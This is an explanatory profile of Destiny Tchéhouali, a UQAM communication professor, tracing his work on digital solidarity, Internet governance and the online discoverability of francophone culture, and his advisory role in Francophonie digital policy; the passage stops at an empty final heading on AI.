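# Destiny Tchéhouali: career, research and public positions on digital culture and AI governance

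## Who is Destiny Tchéhouali, and how did he become a professor at UQAM?

Destiny Tchéhouali is a Beninese-Canadian professor of international communication at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), a French-language public university. He studies how digital networks and platforms affect culture, especially whether users of the big streaming services ever come across works in French. Francophone governments and institutions consult him because they spend public money on films, books and music whose visibility depends on companies they do not control. In *Comment la découvrabilité est devenue un enjeu politique majeur de la Francophonie*, an interview article for the news site Le Petit Journal, Bertrand de Petigny (2026) introduces him as the holder of a Québec research chair on francophone artificial intelligence and digital technology. He shares that chair with the sociologist Jonathan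 Roberge.

His early work dealt with the digital divide, meaning unequal access to digital networks and unequal ability to use them, between or within countries. People can live in an area with network coverage and still be unable to use it. Olivier Sagna, a lecturer at the Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar, described this problem in Collectif eAtlas F.A.O.'s *Sociétés africaines de l'information* (2012), a volume on technology and local government in West Africa. He wrote that telecommunications networks in Africa often covered around 90 per cent of a country's territory and population, but a great many people were still too poor to benefit from them.

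Tchéhouali later took up Internet governance, the rules, standards and institutions by which governments, companies, engineers and civil society run the Internet. He became known for his work on discoverability, the capacity of a work online to reach people who were not looking for it, through search, display and recommendation. A Québec song can be in a streaming catalogue, where anyone who types its title can find it, and still have almost no discoverability if the service never puts it in a playlist or on a home page. The Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF), the intergovernmental organisation of French-speaking states and governments, commissioned his first study of discoverability and later consulted him as an adviser.

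### Castres, Toulouse and the thesis

The earliest documented part of Tchéhouali's education is a master's degree in "e-administration and digital solidarity" at Castres, a town in south-western France. (Digital solidarity means that richer countries and cities should help poorer ones get access to information technology.) According to the Collectif eAtlas F.A.O. volume, two geographers, Emmanuel Eveno and Mathieu Vidal, opened the course in 2007. They wanted half the students to be French and half foreign, and people applied from Senegal, Algeria, Benin, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Tchéhouali was probably among the first students, since he was already working in the field in 2008. The course closed after the 2011–2012 academic year.

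He went on to a doctorate in the geography of the information society at Toulouse, which Eveno supervised and Sagna co-supervised. According to MUFRAMEX (2023), a Franco-Mexican university centre in Toulouse, Eveno studies how city authorities use information technology to govern and how residents use it.

The idea that geographers should study the Internet was fairly recent. Eveno and his colleagues disputed the view, held by many writers around 2000, that the new networks would abolish distance and turn the world into Marshall McLuhan's "global village". They expected different places to develop different kinds of information society through different public policies, so they studied town halls, regional programmes and NGOs. Their network for francophone West Africa, eAtlas F.A.O., brought researchers together with local officials and aid organisations. Its three conferences and two workshops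 had drawn 228 participants by 2012. Tchéhouali sat on the platform with the network's founding members at the third conference, in Cotonou, Benin, in October 2011.

No African professor could then direct a thesis on the geography of information technology, so African students who wanted to write one had to go to France or Canada. Eveno knew the technology but did not claim to be an Africa specialist, so he and Sagna, who came from another discipline but knew the African side, divided the supervision. There is no obvious reason to doubt this account, but it comes from a chapter that Tchéhouali wrote with Eveno, Vidal and two other geographers, so the evidence for his student years is essentially his own and his teachers'.

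The same chapter lists his thesis, whose title begins "Les politiques et actions internationales de solidarité numérique". According to its title, the thesis tests those policies against the actual spread of information and communication technologies (ICT) in West Africa. It was still in progress in October 2012. He presumably finished it by 2014, when he took up a postdoctoral post, but the year of the defence is undocumented.

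The policies he examined grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In February 2003, during the preparations, President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund. According to Sagna, some countries were lukewarm and the developed ones rejected it outright. But a parallel summit of cities and local authorities approved the proposal in Lyon that December, and a forum of African local authorities backed it again in Dakar in 2005. These efforts led to the World Digital Solidarity Fund and the World Digital Solidarity Agency, whose task was to narrow the digital divide through international programmes aimed specifically at African countries.

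According to the English abstract, *International digital solidarity policies and diffusion of ICT in West Africa*, Tchéhouali studied how African countries could raise the people, money and technology they needed to take part in the information society. He also compared what international bodies had promised with what they had carried out in West Africa. He argued that digital solidarity did not really break with traditional technical assistance projects, although its supporters had presented it as a new form of cooperation between North and South. He also found gaps between the stated objectives of international policies and the actions that followed on the ground.

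He reached this verdict while working for one of the two institutions he was assessing, which gave him an inside view but also a stake in the result, though the verdict is unlikely to have flattered his employer. Sagna reached a similar conclusion on a narrower subject in his chapter of the 2012 volume. He wrote that foreign-funded digital projects in African local authorities generally did not last beyond the project cycle, and that many councils had put up websites with little useful or current information, mainly to showcase elected officials. His agreement is weak corroboration, since he was Tchéhouali's co-supervisor and the two had been discussing the same cases. Tchéhouali's own chapter covered five years of experiments in decentralised cooperation, the direct partnerships between local authorities in richer and poorer countries.

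### From development work to CEIM

The fullest dated account of his working life is *Destiny Tchéhouali*, an entry in ICANNWiki, a collaborative encyclopedia of Internet governance. It lists him as a programme specialist in France from 2008 to 2013 for the World Digital Solidarity Agency, a French NGO. According to an information sheet from France Diplomatie, the French foreign ministry's public information service, the agency worked in some countries of francophone Africa, where it provided training, supplied equipment, put partners in touch with one another and shared knowledge about health, education and sustainable development.

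His next job, in 2013–2014, was as a team manager and digital marketing adviser at a Canadian telecommunications company that ICANNWiki does not name. It is the only clearly commercial job in his record and presumably the reason he moved to Canada, though the sources do not link the job to the move.

In 2014 he joined UQAM's Centre for the Study of Integration and Globalization (CEIM) as a postdoctoral researcher. Michèle Rioux, a political scientist who works on international organisations, telecommunications and the cultural industries, had directed the centre since 2011. According to her biography in the booklet for IEIM's *1er Forum sur la Gouvernance de l’Internet au Québec* (2017), she led a study in 2014–2015 for the French ministries of culture and foreign affairs on how to apply UNESCO's convention on the diversity of cultural expressions in the digital age. The 2005 convention,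 which recognises the right of states to support their own culture, predates the rise of streaming platforms. ICANNWiki lists both ministries among the bodies for which Tchéhouali did research or consulting, so he may well have worked on the study.

His research focus shifted in these years. His thesis had been about whether people in West Africa could get online. By 2017, his IEIM biography listed the effect of digital technology on the diversity of cultural expressions first among his research interests, ahead of the geopolitics of cyberspace and international cooperation on Internet governance. He kept up his earlier interest by advising governments in Africa, Europe and Canada on digital development, as well as the OIF, UNESCO, the European Commission and the secretariat of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group of states.

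In January 2017, he started a research body, the Observatory of Networks and Interconnections in the Digital Society (ORISON, from its French name), and became its director. Rioux chaired its scientific council. ORISON launched publicly eight months later, at the Montréal conference.

### ISOC Québec, ICANN and the 2017 forum

Alongside his research, he rose through the Internet Society, an international association that promotes an open Internet. He joined in 2011 through its Next Generation Leaders programme, which trains younger professionals. ICANNWiki lists him as a 2012 alumnus of the programme, so he may have completed it the year after he joined.

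The association's Québec chapter, ISOC Québec, dates from 2000. ICANN's *ISOC Québec*, an earlier version of a community site profile, reports more than 700 members in and outside the province. The chapter campaigns for an open and transparent Internet, for fairly priced access points spread fairly across the territory, and for teaching people to use the network well. It also promotes local services and content. Tchéhouali had examined similar aims in West Africa, while the chapter pursues them in a rich society that also has remote regions.

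He sat on the chapter's board in 2015 and 2016 and became president in January 2017. The end date of his presidency is undocumented. ICANNWiki lists him in office "to present", but the latest dated event in the entry is from June 2018, and ICANN names him as president only in that superseded profile. The Internet Society's *Destiny Tchéhouali*, an undated author biography from after his appointment at UQAM, describes him as a professor and as director of ORISON but doesn't mention the presidency. This is weak evidence that he had stepped down, since a short biography can omit a current office.

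The presidency also brought him into contact with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates the names and numerical addresses computers use to find each other on the Internet. It decides, for example, which domain endings, such as .com or .quebec, may exist and who runs them. Tchéhouali attended two ICANN meetings as a fellow, in Abu Dhabi in November 2017 and in Panama City in June 2018. The fellowship helps newcomers attend meetings and learn how the organisation works, but does not give them a vote. From 2017 he also belonged to two of the groups through which outsiders take part in ICANN's policy discussions, one for individual Internet users in North America and one for not-for-profit organisations.

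The main public event of his first year as president was the first Québec Internet Governance Forum, held on 19 September 2017 at the Société des arts technologiques in Montréal. He spoke there as president of ISOC Québec and director of the new observatory. The forum's six panels, as IEIM lists them, ran from open government data to digital inclusion, with one on access and the digital divide. Artificial intelligence came up only in the last panel, together with e-commerce, blockchain and the Internet of Things. The programme listed two ICANN vice-presidents, Adiel Akplogan and Pierre Dandjinou, for the panel on the geopolitics of Internet governance. Akplogan had helped set up some of Africa's first private Internet providers in the 1990s, and Dandjinou had run a consulting firm from Cotonou and Dakar.

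Another panel discussed the discoverability of local content. One speaker, Danielle Desjardins, had written two reports on discoverability in 2016 for the Canada Media Fund, the National Film Board and Telefilm Canada, which are public funders or producers of Canadian film and television. Another, the composer Jean-Robert Bisaillon, was developing software to manage music metadata, the descriptive information a platform needs to sort and suggest a recording. The term was therefore already in use in Canada, and practical work was under way, when Tchéhouali took up the subject. The same year, at an OIF meeting in Beirut, he proposed extending that work to French-language culture across the francophone world.

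### The appointment at UQAM

Tchéhouali became professor of international communication at UQAM in June 2018, according to ICANNWiki. The university's reasons for choosing him are undocumented. He had a doctorate in geography and had already spent four years in one of UQAM's research centres, working under a political scientist. Across geography, political science and communication, his work has concerned who controls networks and who is left out of them.

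When he was appointed, his teaching and research covered international Internet governance, digital innovation in developing countries, and the effect of information technology and international communication on local cultures. His work on digital innovation dates back to Castres and Toulouse, and the OIF study would further develop his work on local cultures.

Five years later, in March 2023, Tchehouali (2023) still signed as a professor in the Department of Social and Public Communication in *Lettre d’appui à la candidature de monsieur François Audet au rectorat*, a letter supporting a colleague's bid to lead the university. He also signed as holder of the UNESCO chair in communication and technologies for development. Magda Fusaro had held that chair before him. The programme for his 2017 forum listed her, then a UQAM vice-rector, to give a welcome address.

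## What has his research on discoverability found?

Tchéhouali's best-known figures come from a 2020 study for the OIF, which he wrote with Christian Agbobli, a colleague at UQAM. Nearly all the prize-winning francophone musicians they looked up were available on the big platforms, but French-language music made up only 13 per cent of the recommendations they collected on Deezer, a French streaming service. On their own, these figures are only weak evidence that algorithms treat French-language music unfairly. To show that, researchers would need data that the platforms do not share.

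### How a work can be available and still go unseen

Songs now get into a service's catalogue easily, because storing one more costs very little and services compete to offer everything. Being found is harder, and the difficulties start with metadata. OIF's *Pour une initiative francophone en faveur de la découvrabilité en ligne* (2021), a brochure that publicised the study, distinguishes descriptive metadata, which help people find a work, from legal metadata, which help its authors get paid. Other metadata help catalogue and authenticate the work. If the descriptive metadata are poor, a search engine has little to match with a user's query.

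In an invented example, a singer in Cotonou releases a song in French. Her distributor delivers it to a streaming service but leaves the language field blank and files the song under "world music". Listeners can find the song by typing its title, but not by searching for Beninese songs in French, because nothing in its metadata connects it with those words.

The home page has room for a few dozen titles, and the service fills it with songs it expects to do well. In the first month, 400 people see the Cotonou song and 40 save it, while 100,000 see an American single and 10,000 save it. One in ten people who saw each song saved it, but a system that ranks songs by total saves will put the American single far ahead and show it to even more people the next month.

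Personal recommendations can widen the gap. Christophe Magis (2024), in *Les mutations algorithmiques des politiques culturelles*, describes two methods, which services can combine. Collaborative filtering suggests songs that people with similar tastes have enjoyed, and content-based filtering suggests songs from the same categories as those the user already plays. The Cotonou song has only 40 fans, so collaborative filtering has little data to use, and the vague genre label makes content-based filtering less accurate.

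Real services use many more signals than total saves, and OIF notes that they generally treat their criteria as trade secrets. But the loop in the example is close to one Tchéhouali described to an audience in Montréal in *Accroître le potentiel de découvrabilité des contenus culturels francophones diversifiés en ligne* (2024). Algorithms select what is likely to please the most people, then use the results of earlier algorithms to make new predictions. He argued that this directs attention to a small number of star products and leaves a gap between the diversity on offer and the diversity people consume.

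### From the proposal to the study

In *Comment la découvrabilité est devenue un enjeu politique majeur de la Francophonie*, Tchéhouali writes that the OIF welcomed his proposal for the study at the 2017 meeting in Beirut and decided to commission it.

The written record suggests that he proposed the study in Paris. Bernadette Dufrêne's *Perspectives de recherche* (2020), a volume of research proposals for the OIF, includes the minutes of a new expert committee that met there on 10 July 2017. Tchéhouali was a member, and the minutes already list his study of discoverability among ten proposed studies. The committee allowed for a second meeting that year, so the two accounts could both be right, but the only source for Beirut is his own recollection. He did write the proposal, which the volume prints under his name.

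He began the proposal with the OIF's ranking of French as the fourth language of the Internet by number of users, but pointed out that this did not show whether people came across works in French. He wrote that producing and distributing a film or a song had become easier, and that the real difficulty was getting attention for it once it was online. His ten questions included whether the growing number of platforms gave French-language works more visibility or merely split their audience, how the commercial strategies behind recommendation algorithms affected these works, and whether someone should create a francophone Netflix.

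The plan was broader than the eventual study, covering books, fashion, design, visual arts and photography as well as music and film. *Access and Discoverability of Francophone Cultural and Linguistic Diversity* (2021), a notice from the circus arts association En Piste, confirms that Tchéhouali and Agbobli wrote the study and lists its sectors as audiovisual, film and music.

The two men worked on it from 2018 to 2020. According to de Petigny's interview article, their 115-page report covers music and audiovisual platforms in francophone Africa, Europe and America, and documents an imbalance in visibility between French-language and English-language productions.

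They also held an international conference at Québec's national library in Montréal on 23 and 24 October 2019. More than 250 people from about twenty francophone countries took part. The article presents the conference as a follow-up to the report, but the report came out later. The dates come from the foreword to Tchéhouali and Agbobli (2020), *Accessibilité et découvrabilité des contenus culturels francophones*, a companion volume of research articles and testimony.

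### The 2020 figures

OIF published four figures from the study. Ninety-seven per cent of the francophone musicians who won the "Talents" and "Découvertes" prizes of the French international radio station RFI between 1981 and 2017 were on YouTube and iTunes, and 91 per cent were on Spotify. On Deezer, 33,394 of about 260,000 recommendations, or 13 per cent, were for French-language albums or songs. Ten per cent of the 1,333 artists Deezer recommended most came from francophone countries or had a link to titles in French.

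According to Magis, the researchers opened a Deezer account, recorded each day how the recommended titles were performing, and compared this with the general presence of French-language content. This is a sensible way to study a system from outside, but an account's recommendations depend on its history and probably on its country, so one test account can't represent listeners in Dakar, Brussels and Montréal.

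The bigger problem is that the brochure gives no baseline for the 13 per cent. It doesn't include the share of Deezer's catalogue, or of listening, that was in French. At 13 per cent, Deezer was recommending French-language music generously if it made up 5 per cent of the catalogue, but neglecting it if it made up 30 per cent. The brochure also gives no figure for English-language music on Deezer, and the other 87 per cent can't all be counted as English because it presumably included Spanish, Arabic and instrumental music.

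The prizewinner figures are good evidence that established francophone musicians had little trouble getting into the catalogues. But they cover different artists and platforms from the Deezer test, so they don't show that the prizewinners went unrecommended. The 10 per cent figure also mixes origin with language, so a Senegalese musician who sings in Wolof could count towards it.

The four include no comparable figure for film and television. The brochure does include one for Netflix, where 70 per cent of viewing supposedly followed the platform's own recommendations, but attributes it to the data company Statista.

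All these figures are more than six years old. They describe the services as they were around 2020, on a platform much smaller than Spotify.

### Low visibility or low demand?

In the invented example, an analyst who saw only the number of saves would conclude that hardly anyone wanted the Cotonou song. If the analyst also knew how many people had seen it, they would conclude that it was as appealing as the American single. That requires records of what the service displayed and to whom, which the service has no obvious reason to share.

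OIF (2021) used the three discoverability criteria from the 2020 report in a further study of online culture. It found few public statistics on the French-speaking parts of the regions it covered, and no audience measurement specific to them.

People also find works in ways that have little to do with algorithms. In the companion volume, Romuald Jamet reports from interviews that discovering music in Québec is deeply social. Tchéhouali, Agbobli, Christine Thoër and Florence Millerand studied how Québecers aged 18 to 25 watch series and found that they particularly valued the freedom to choose what they watched and when. If some of them chose English-language series because they preferred them, or because their friends were watching them, a better recommendation system would change less than its advocates hope. But people can't develop a preference for series they never see, so present tastes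 aren't a neutral measure of demand.

Tchéhouali told de Petigny that researchers had very little data on how people behaved on the big international platforms, so he approached Hélène Zemmour, head of digital services at the French-language television network TV5MONDE, around the launch of its streaming platform, TV5MONDE+. TV5MONDE and Québec university teams then formed a partnership in 2020. For three years, the researchers studied what viewers watched and how they discovered it.

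The partnership is plausible, and Zemmour contributed to the companion volume, so the two had been in contact. But the interview is the only evidence for the partnership's length and contents, and its findings are undocumented. In his 2024 presentation, Tchéhouali listed a current project, "Découvrir autrement" ("discovering differently"), on how to get people to watch a wider range of francophone films and programmes. It may have grown out of the TV5MONDE work, though he didn't link the two.

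TV5MONDE+ users have already chosen a French-language service, so even good data on their behaviour can't show how a Belgian documentary or an Ivorian series would fare on Netflix. It can show only whether such works get noticed among other francophone ones.

### The work of LATICCE

Others at UQAM also worked on discoverability. LATICCE, the university's laboratory on discoverability and the cultural industries, is part of CEIM, and Michèle Rioux directs both. According to *Le défi de la découvrabilité* (2020), a guide from CDEC, a Canadian coalition for cultural diversity, CEIM began a study in 2018 of the online promotion and distribution of French-Canadian works. LATICCE published the report in February 2020.

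The OIF study therefore ran alongside LATICCE's and covered similar questions across a much larger area. The groups also shared people. Rioux co-wrote a chapter on regulating online music for the companion volume with Jean-Robert Bisaillon, the metadata specialist from the 2017 forum, and Maud Boisnard. The collaboration has continued. LATICCE (2026) listed Tchéhouali as a speaker in a discussion of certified data and AI agents at its study day on 20 May 2026.

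### Recommendations and criticism

The OIF report's first recommendation was to position local and national francophone works as niche products, through quotas that would apply to the recommendation systems of transnational platforms. The report also proposed "diversity playlists", support for alternative platforms, and digital training for artists, cultural professionals and civil society organisations.

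Magis, who teaches communication at Université Paris 8, has published the most detailed criticism. He thinks the quota proposal is much weaker than it sounds, because it relies on labels, producers and agents to persuade the platforms to include their artists, and the quotas cover only the special playlists. The other measures mostly involve artists and audiences adapting to the algorithms. In his view, this accepts the platforms' power as a given and abandons the older aim of regulating how companies finance and organise culture.

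Magis also objects to the OIF report's measurements. Economists usually assess cultural diversity by variety (how many different titles there are), balance (how evenly sales are spread among them) and disparity (how much the titles differ from one another). According to Magis, the report examines several aspects of discoverability but reduces each to a single variable and never connects them. He adds that a work in French isn't necessarily distinctive, since a multinational can produce a standardised series in any language. The report notes that African works are doubly invisible within the French-language supply, but he finds no specific proposals for them.

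The objection about measurement seems right, and the Deezer figure illustrates it. A service could raise its figure from 13 to 30 per cent by recommending the same five French stars to everyone, without helping the singer in Cotonou.

Magis is only partly right that the proposals put little regulatory pressure on the platforms. He himself quotes the report's call for public authorities to intervene in cultural governance, and the 2021 OIF brochure lists quotas, taxes on platforms and transparent algorithms among the possible measures. However, these measures are only named, not developed into detailed rules.

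It is unclear whether Tchéhouali has answered him, but Tchéhouali has taken part in the debate about legislation. Guillaume Blum, Tchéhouali and Romuald Jamet (2024) submitted a brief, *Pour une politique de la découvrabilité*, to the Québec culture ministry's consultation on a legal framework for the discoverability of French-language works.

### Newer measurements

Evidence from France suggests that foreign services do promote some French works. Arcom, the country's audiovisual regulator, and the CNC, its national film centre, studied the home pages of subscription video services in their *Étude sur la mise en œuvre du décret SMAd* (2024). French works that the foreign services had helped to finance in advance appeared there regularly and had high visibility scores compared with other titles on display.

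This finding counts against the general claim that global platforms hide French-language culture. A company has good reason to advertise a series it has paid for, whatever the language. The finding fits Magis's argument that the financing of culture matters as much as the algorithm, but it gives producers in Benin or Québec little reason to expect similar promotion for work Netflix did not finance.

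The figures for African music look worse. Djolo (2025) published an advocacy text from La Percée, a "living laboratory" on francophone music that Tchéhouali presents as part of his current research. According to the text, only one French-speaking artist was among the 20 most-played African artists on Spotify. But this figure counts plays, not recommendations, and countries such as Nigeria and South Africa have very large audiences for their own stars. Like the 2020 figures, it doesn't show whether the cause is low visibility or low demand. Neither of the newer measurements repeats the Deezer test, so they don't show whether the 13 per cent has risen or fallen.

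### His other publications

Tchéhouali did most of his earlier work at CEIM with others. One CEIM report lists him on a team with Rioux and the political scientists Christian Deblock and Gilbert Gagné, so it is hard to tell what he contributed. He also wrote a chapter alone on how the mobile Internet gives people in developing countries access to African culture.

In 2020, besides the two OIF volumes, he wrote an analysis for the federal department of Canadian Heritage on measures to support access to local and national content. The Government of Canada has published it without naming him in the introduction, but Magis's bibliography lists him as the author. He argued that streaming services had greatly increased the supply of culture, but that editorial choices still largely determined what they offered. His three criteria for discoverability were findability, predictability and "recommendability".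 Magis calls them slogans for producers rather than measurable indicators, and predictability does seem hard to score for a song.

Tchéhouali has since extended his work on discoverability from songs and series to academic research. In the 2024 presentation, he asked how academics who publish in French could make their work more visible and keep control of the databases that hold it. The OIF's *La langue française dans le monde* (2026) also covers the discoverability of scientific content, in a section next to the one on culture.

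Recent work also covers books, which were in his 2017 proposal but not in the study. In a white paper on Québec literature, Obvia (2026), an observatory of the social effects of AI, argues that platforms make local works less visible and that recommendation algorithms and AI reinforce this trend.

His most recent book, *Mobilités connectées* (ISTE, 2025), returns to the subject of his thesis, the digital divide. He edited it with Jean Michel Ledjou and Hanitra Randrianasolo, and it compares past and present uses of mobile technology. The editors planned to launch it at a study day at UQAM on 19 March 2026. Université Paris-Saclay's call for papers for that day, *Du Téléphone intelligent aux Systèmes d'Intelligence Artificielle*, treats AI partly as an extension of what people already do with smartphones. For example, it describes AI assistants in education that build on existing mobile learning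 applications, and warns that unequal access could limit who benefits from them.

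## What part has he played in the digital policy of the Francophonie?

Tchéhouali has advised the OIF during years when its member governments wrote discoverability into a series of official texts, none of which is binding on streaming services. His best-documented contribution is to a working group that met in the summer of 2023. The main source for most of his other work with the organisation, including a year in Geneva, is an interview he gave in November 2026. The governments adopted his vocabulary and several of his ideas, but not the quotas that came first among the recommendations in his 2020 report.

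### Support to the OIF from 2021

De Petigny writes in *Comment la découvrabilité est devenue un enjeu politique majeur de la Francophonie* that Tchéhouali assisted the OIF's directorate for French language, culture and diversity from 2021 to 2024, when Nivine Khaled ran it. He helped organise its work on discoverability around three priorities: advocacy, raising awareness, and training for cultural professionals and public decision-makers.

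There is no record of what Tchéhouali wrote or taught for the directorate in those years, but the subject did become an established part of the organisation's work. OIF's *Programmation 2024-2027* (2024), its four-year work plan, includes a project called "Cultural industries and discoverability", on the same level as its distance training for teachers and the Jeux de la Francophonie.

### The 2023 working group

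After a summit in Djerba, Tunisia, in November 2022, the OIF set up an executive working group, known by its French initials GTEN, to propose practical steps on digital policy. The OIF's *Rapport à la Secrétaire générale de la Francophonie* (2023) lists nine members, including Tchéhouali for "Canada/Québec". He was the only university professor. Most of the others worked for governments or public agencies, in countries including France, Benin, Morocco and Vietnam. Martin Dahinden, a former Swiss ambassador, chaired the group. Switzerland chose ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation where he was vice-president, as the main drafter.

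The group held five online sessions, each on one theme with outside experts, then met in Geneva in July and in Paris at the end of August. Its report is dated 15 September 2023. According to the interview article, Tchéhouali took part in 2023 and 2024, but any work the group did after the report is undocumented.

The members made four recommendations:

- The OIF should open a small resource centre, with two or three staff and a rotating committee of nine experts, to map digital initiatives and follow up the organisation's digital strategy.
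- It should lobby more systematically, with "champion" states taking the lead on particular subjects.
- It should train 1,000 specialists in digital governance over five years.
- It should promote French-language content by explaining how AI works to the public and to officials, working with private companies, and holding an annual world week of the digital Francophonie.

The chapter on discoverability cites the 2020 OIF study, and participants suggested a practical guide for people who create or distribute French-language content. The report doesn't attribute ideas to individual members, though Tchéhouali is the most likely person to have pressed for the guide. The group also wrote that AI algorithms often favour content in English, but the published figures from the 2020 study don't show this.

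### Geneva and the francophone forum

Tchéhouali spent a sabbatical in 2024–2025 as expert-researcher in residence at the OIF's permanent representation to the United Nations in Geneva. He worked there with Henri Monceau, who leads the organisation's work on digital and AI governance. The interview is the only source for the residency, but it is plausible because the two men already knew each other. The programme of the OIF's *La Francophonie à la Semaine de l'économie numérique* lists both for a session on discoverability in Geneva on Friday 8 December, which matches the 2023 calendar.

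On 26 June 2025 he spoke by video from Montréal at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, in a session on francophone countries. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #37 Digital and AI Regulation in La Francophonie* (2025), he put French at 6 per cent of web content and argued that recommendation algorithms favoured English. He called discoverability "an eminently political issue, a cultural policy issue". (The summary refers to him as "her" and was probably generated by software, so its paraphrases need some caution.)

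Other speakers said plainly that francophone governments had little influence. Mactar Seck, of the UN Economic Commission for Africa, said that a country could not negotiate effectively on its own with companies such as Google and Facebook. Boukar Michel, Chad's telecommunications minister, complained that francophone ministers often missed the conferences where the big decisions were made, and asked Henri Verdier, France's digital ambassador, whether the French minister was always busy.

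The first francophone forum on digital governance followed nine days later. It took place in Geneva on 5 and 6 July 2025, just before a UN meeting there on the information society, according to the programme of the *Forum Francophone de la Gouvernance du Numérique et de l'IA* (2025). The first day opened with a panel on international governance, then covered digital inclusion, followed by diversity and discoverability. The second day covered who controls data, how to protect it and how poorer countries can use it.

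Tchéhouali spoke on the discoverability panel with the Senegalese rapper Didier Awadi, Antoine Boilley of the French regulator Arcom, and Hannah Taïeb of Spideo, who works on how platforms promote content. He was also an expert in a workshop on measuring the cultural and linguistic variety of online content. Such a measure could help supply the baseline his Deezer figure lacked. Nobody from Google, Netflix, Spotify or Deezer was on the list of speakers, so the companies that hold the data were largely missing.

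According to the interview article, he also helped to organise the forum. The programme lists him only as a speaker and workshop expert, which neither confirms nor contradicts this.

The forum's date is somewhat unclear. In September 2026, Whitehead (2026) reported in *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum* that the OIF had held its first such forum in Geneva. This was probably the July 2025 event, since the city, the organiser and the word "first" all match, and Afnic (2025), the association that manages France's .fr domain, had already written about a francophone forum on digital and AI governance in its December 2025 newsletter. However, fourteen months is a long delay for a news report, so a separate meeting in 2026 remains possible.

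### UNESCO

His work for UNESCO is much harder to date. He had advised the organisation by 2017, and a UNESCO official, Hu Xianhong, was on the December panel with him and Monceau. In slides for a March 2024 talk, Tchehouali (2024) listed a UNESCO reflection group on the diversity of cultural expressions in the digital environment, dated 2023–2025. He presented it as a sign that institutions were mobilising and did not list himself as a member. The UNESCO chair he holds at UQAM is a university post, so it doesn't show that he had an expert mandate either.

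### What the governments promised

The most detailed of the official texts is OIF's *Stratégie de la Francophonie numérique 2022-2026* (2021), which ministers adopted by videoconference on 10 December 2021. It has five areas of action. The fourth is to "improve the discoverability of French-language digital content", and the fifth covers innovation, including AI that is responsible and respects human rights. On discoverability, the ministers planned to:

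- work with platform owners to improve recommendation algorithms;
- promote alternative platforms;
- train people in culture and education;
- strengthen the ability of states to regulate and to get access to data.

The ministers wrote that the strategy "commits all member states and governments". They promised an action plan within six months, annual reporting and "the necessary resources", but set no budget and no penalty for governments that do nothing. A review of their previous strategy, adopted in Kinshasa in 2012, had found that it needed sustained monitoring and better coordination. An action plan existed by 2023, when GTEN used it. The group's first recommendation was a centre to coordinate and monitor the strategy, which suggests that coordination and monitoring were still weak.

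According to ITU's *Déclaration de Djerba* (2023), digital technology was the theme of the Djerba summit on 19 and 20 November 2022. The leaders adopted a separate declaration on the French language, which, according to OIF (2022), became the Francophonie's reference text on the subject. The guide to OIF's *Déclaration sur la langue française dans la diversité linguistique de la Francophonie* (2023) summarises one of the declaration's commitments as encouraging the "creation, distribution, circulation and discoverability" of cultural content in French, which a government could do with almost any cultural programme.

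Two years later, at the summit in Villers-Cotterêts and Paris, the leaders appealed directly to the platforms. In OIF's *Appel de Villers-Cotterêts* (2024), dated 4 October, they asked companies to contribute to "the discoverability of francophone cultural and scientific content", and of content in the national and local languages of francophone countries. They also asked for generative AI models to be trained on a variety of languages, for information about the data collected for training, and for algorithms that can be explained to users.

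The leaders also asked platforms to give francophone researchers easier access to their data, which Tchéhouali had lacked when he approached TV5MONDE for his research. The same clause protects the confidentiality of algorithms that count as trade secrets, so a company could release some figures on what it displayed and still refuse to explain how it chose what to display.

The call is a request from governments to companies that were not parties to it, and the only follow-up it provides for is regular monitoring by the OIF. The summit's main declaration is more forceful, but towards the Francophonie's own institutions. In article 20, quoted in the French Ministère de la Culture's *Sommet de Villers-Cotterêts pour l'intelligence artificielle des francophones*, the leaders "enjoin" these institutions to put in place solutions for discoverability and for training generative AI in French. The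 institutions can run projects and lobby, but they don't control recommendations on platforms such as Spotify.

The next summit took place in Phnom Penh on 15 and 16 November 2026. Just before it, diplomats were focused on the choice of the next secretary-general, according to *Francophonie : faut-il perdre un poste pour gagner en influence ?* (2026). De Petigny's *Entretien exclusif* (2026) shows Brice Armel Simeu, who founded a Québec platform project that grew out of LATICCE's research, at a workshop on discoverability there, so the subject was on the programme in some form. It is unclear whether the leaders made any new commitment on discoverability or AI.

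All these commitments are political, so a government that ignores them risks some embarrassment in front of other governments, and a platform risks less. Enforceable obligations have to come from national or European law, such as the rules Verdier mentioned at the Internet Governance Forum, which require platforms to invest in local production.

### How much of this was his doing?

Tchéhouali describes the official texts accurately. The strategy makes discoverability one of its main areas, the leaders at Djerba endorsed it, and the Villers-Cotterêts call connects it to AI. How far he caused any of this is a separate question. The interview article tells the story through him, so it naturally puts him near the centre.

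Tchéhouali probably made a real contribution to the strategy. The OIF commissioned his study and published it in 2020, and ministers adopted the strategy at the end of 2021, the year he began to assist the directorate. His report's recommendations included alternative platforms and digital training, and both are in the strategy. The ministers added that new platforms should not scatter the supply or fragment audiences, which is close to a question he had raised in his 2017 proposal. This evidence is not proof, since anyone who thought about francophone platforms for long would probably have had the same worry.

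He did not invent the idea, and the interview article doesn't credit him with it. Governments also had their own reasons to act. France and Québec have a joint strategy on discoverability. In its foreword, published by the Ministère de la Culture et des Communications du Québec, the minister Mathieu Lacombe presents the policy as a way to preserve cultural sovereignty, meaning a society's ability to decide how its own culture is made, distributed and seen. Most of the measures in the Gouvernement du Québec's summary are modest, such as an updated online course, a guide to what influences people's choices online, and a joint analysis of why some French-language works are unavailable.

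Québec also had an advisory committee on discoverability, whose January 2024 report Tchéhouali cited in his slides. Francophone culture ministers later issued a declaration on the subject that builds on the Djerba and Villers-Cotterêts texts. Two governments, with their culture ministries, diplomats and budgets, could do far more than one professor to get the word "discoverability" into a summit declaration. But they still needed someone to define the problem and supply figures, and Tchéhouali and Agbobli largely did that for the OIF.

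By 2026, the idea of discoverability no longer depended on Tchéhouali. The OIF gave it a chapter in its 2026 report on the French language and called it a strategic issue in the heading. In June, the OIF's secretary-general, Louise Mushikiwabo, described discoverability as a major issue at an event on AI and francophone content, according to *Minister Françoise Remarck advocates for artificial intelligence to serve Francophone cultural sovereignty* (2026), a notice from Côte d'Ivoire's Ministère de la Culture et de la Francophonie.

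His influence looks weakest on quotas, the most demanding measure for platforms in his report. Ministers did not include them in the 2021 strategy, and the leaders at Villers-Cotterêts did not ask for them. GTEN did not recommend them either, although he was a member.

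## What posts does he hold now, and what does he argue about AI?

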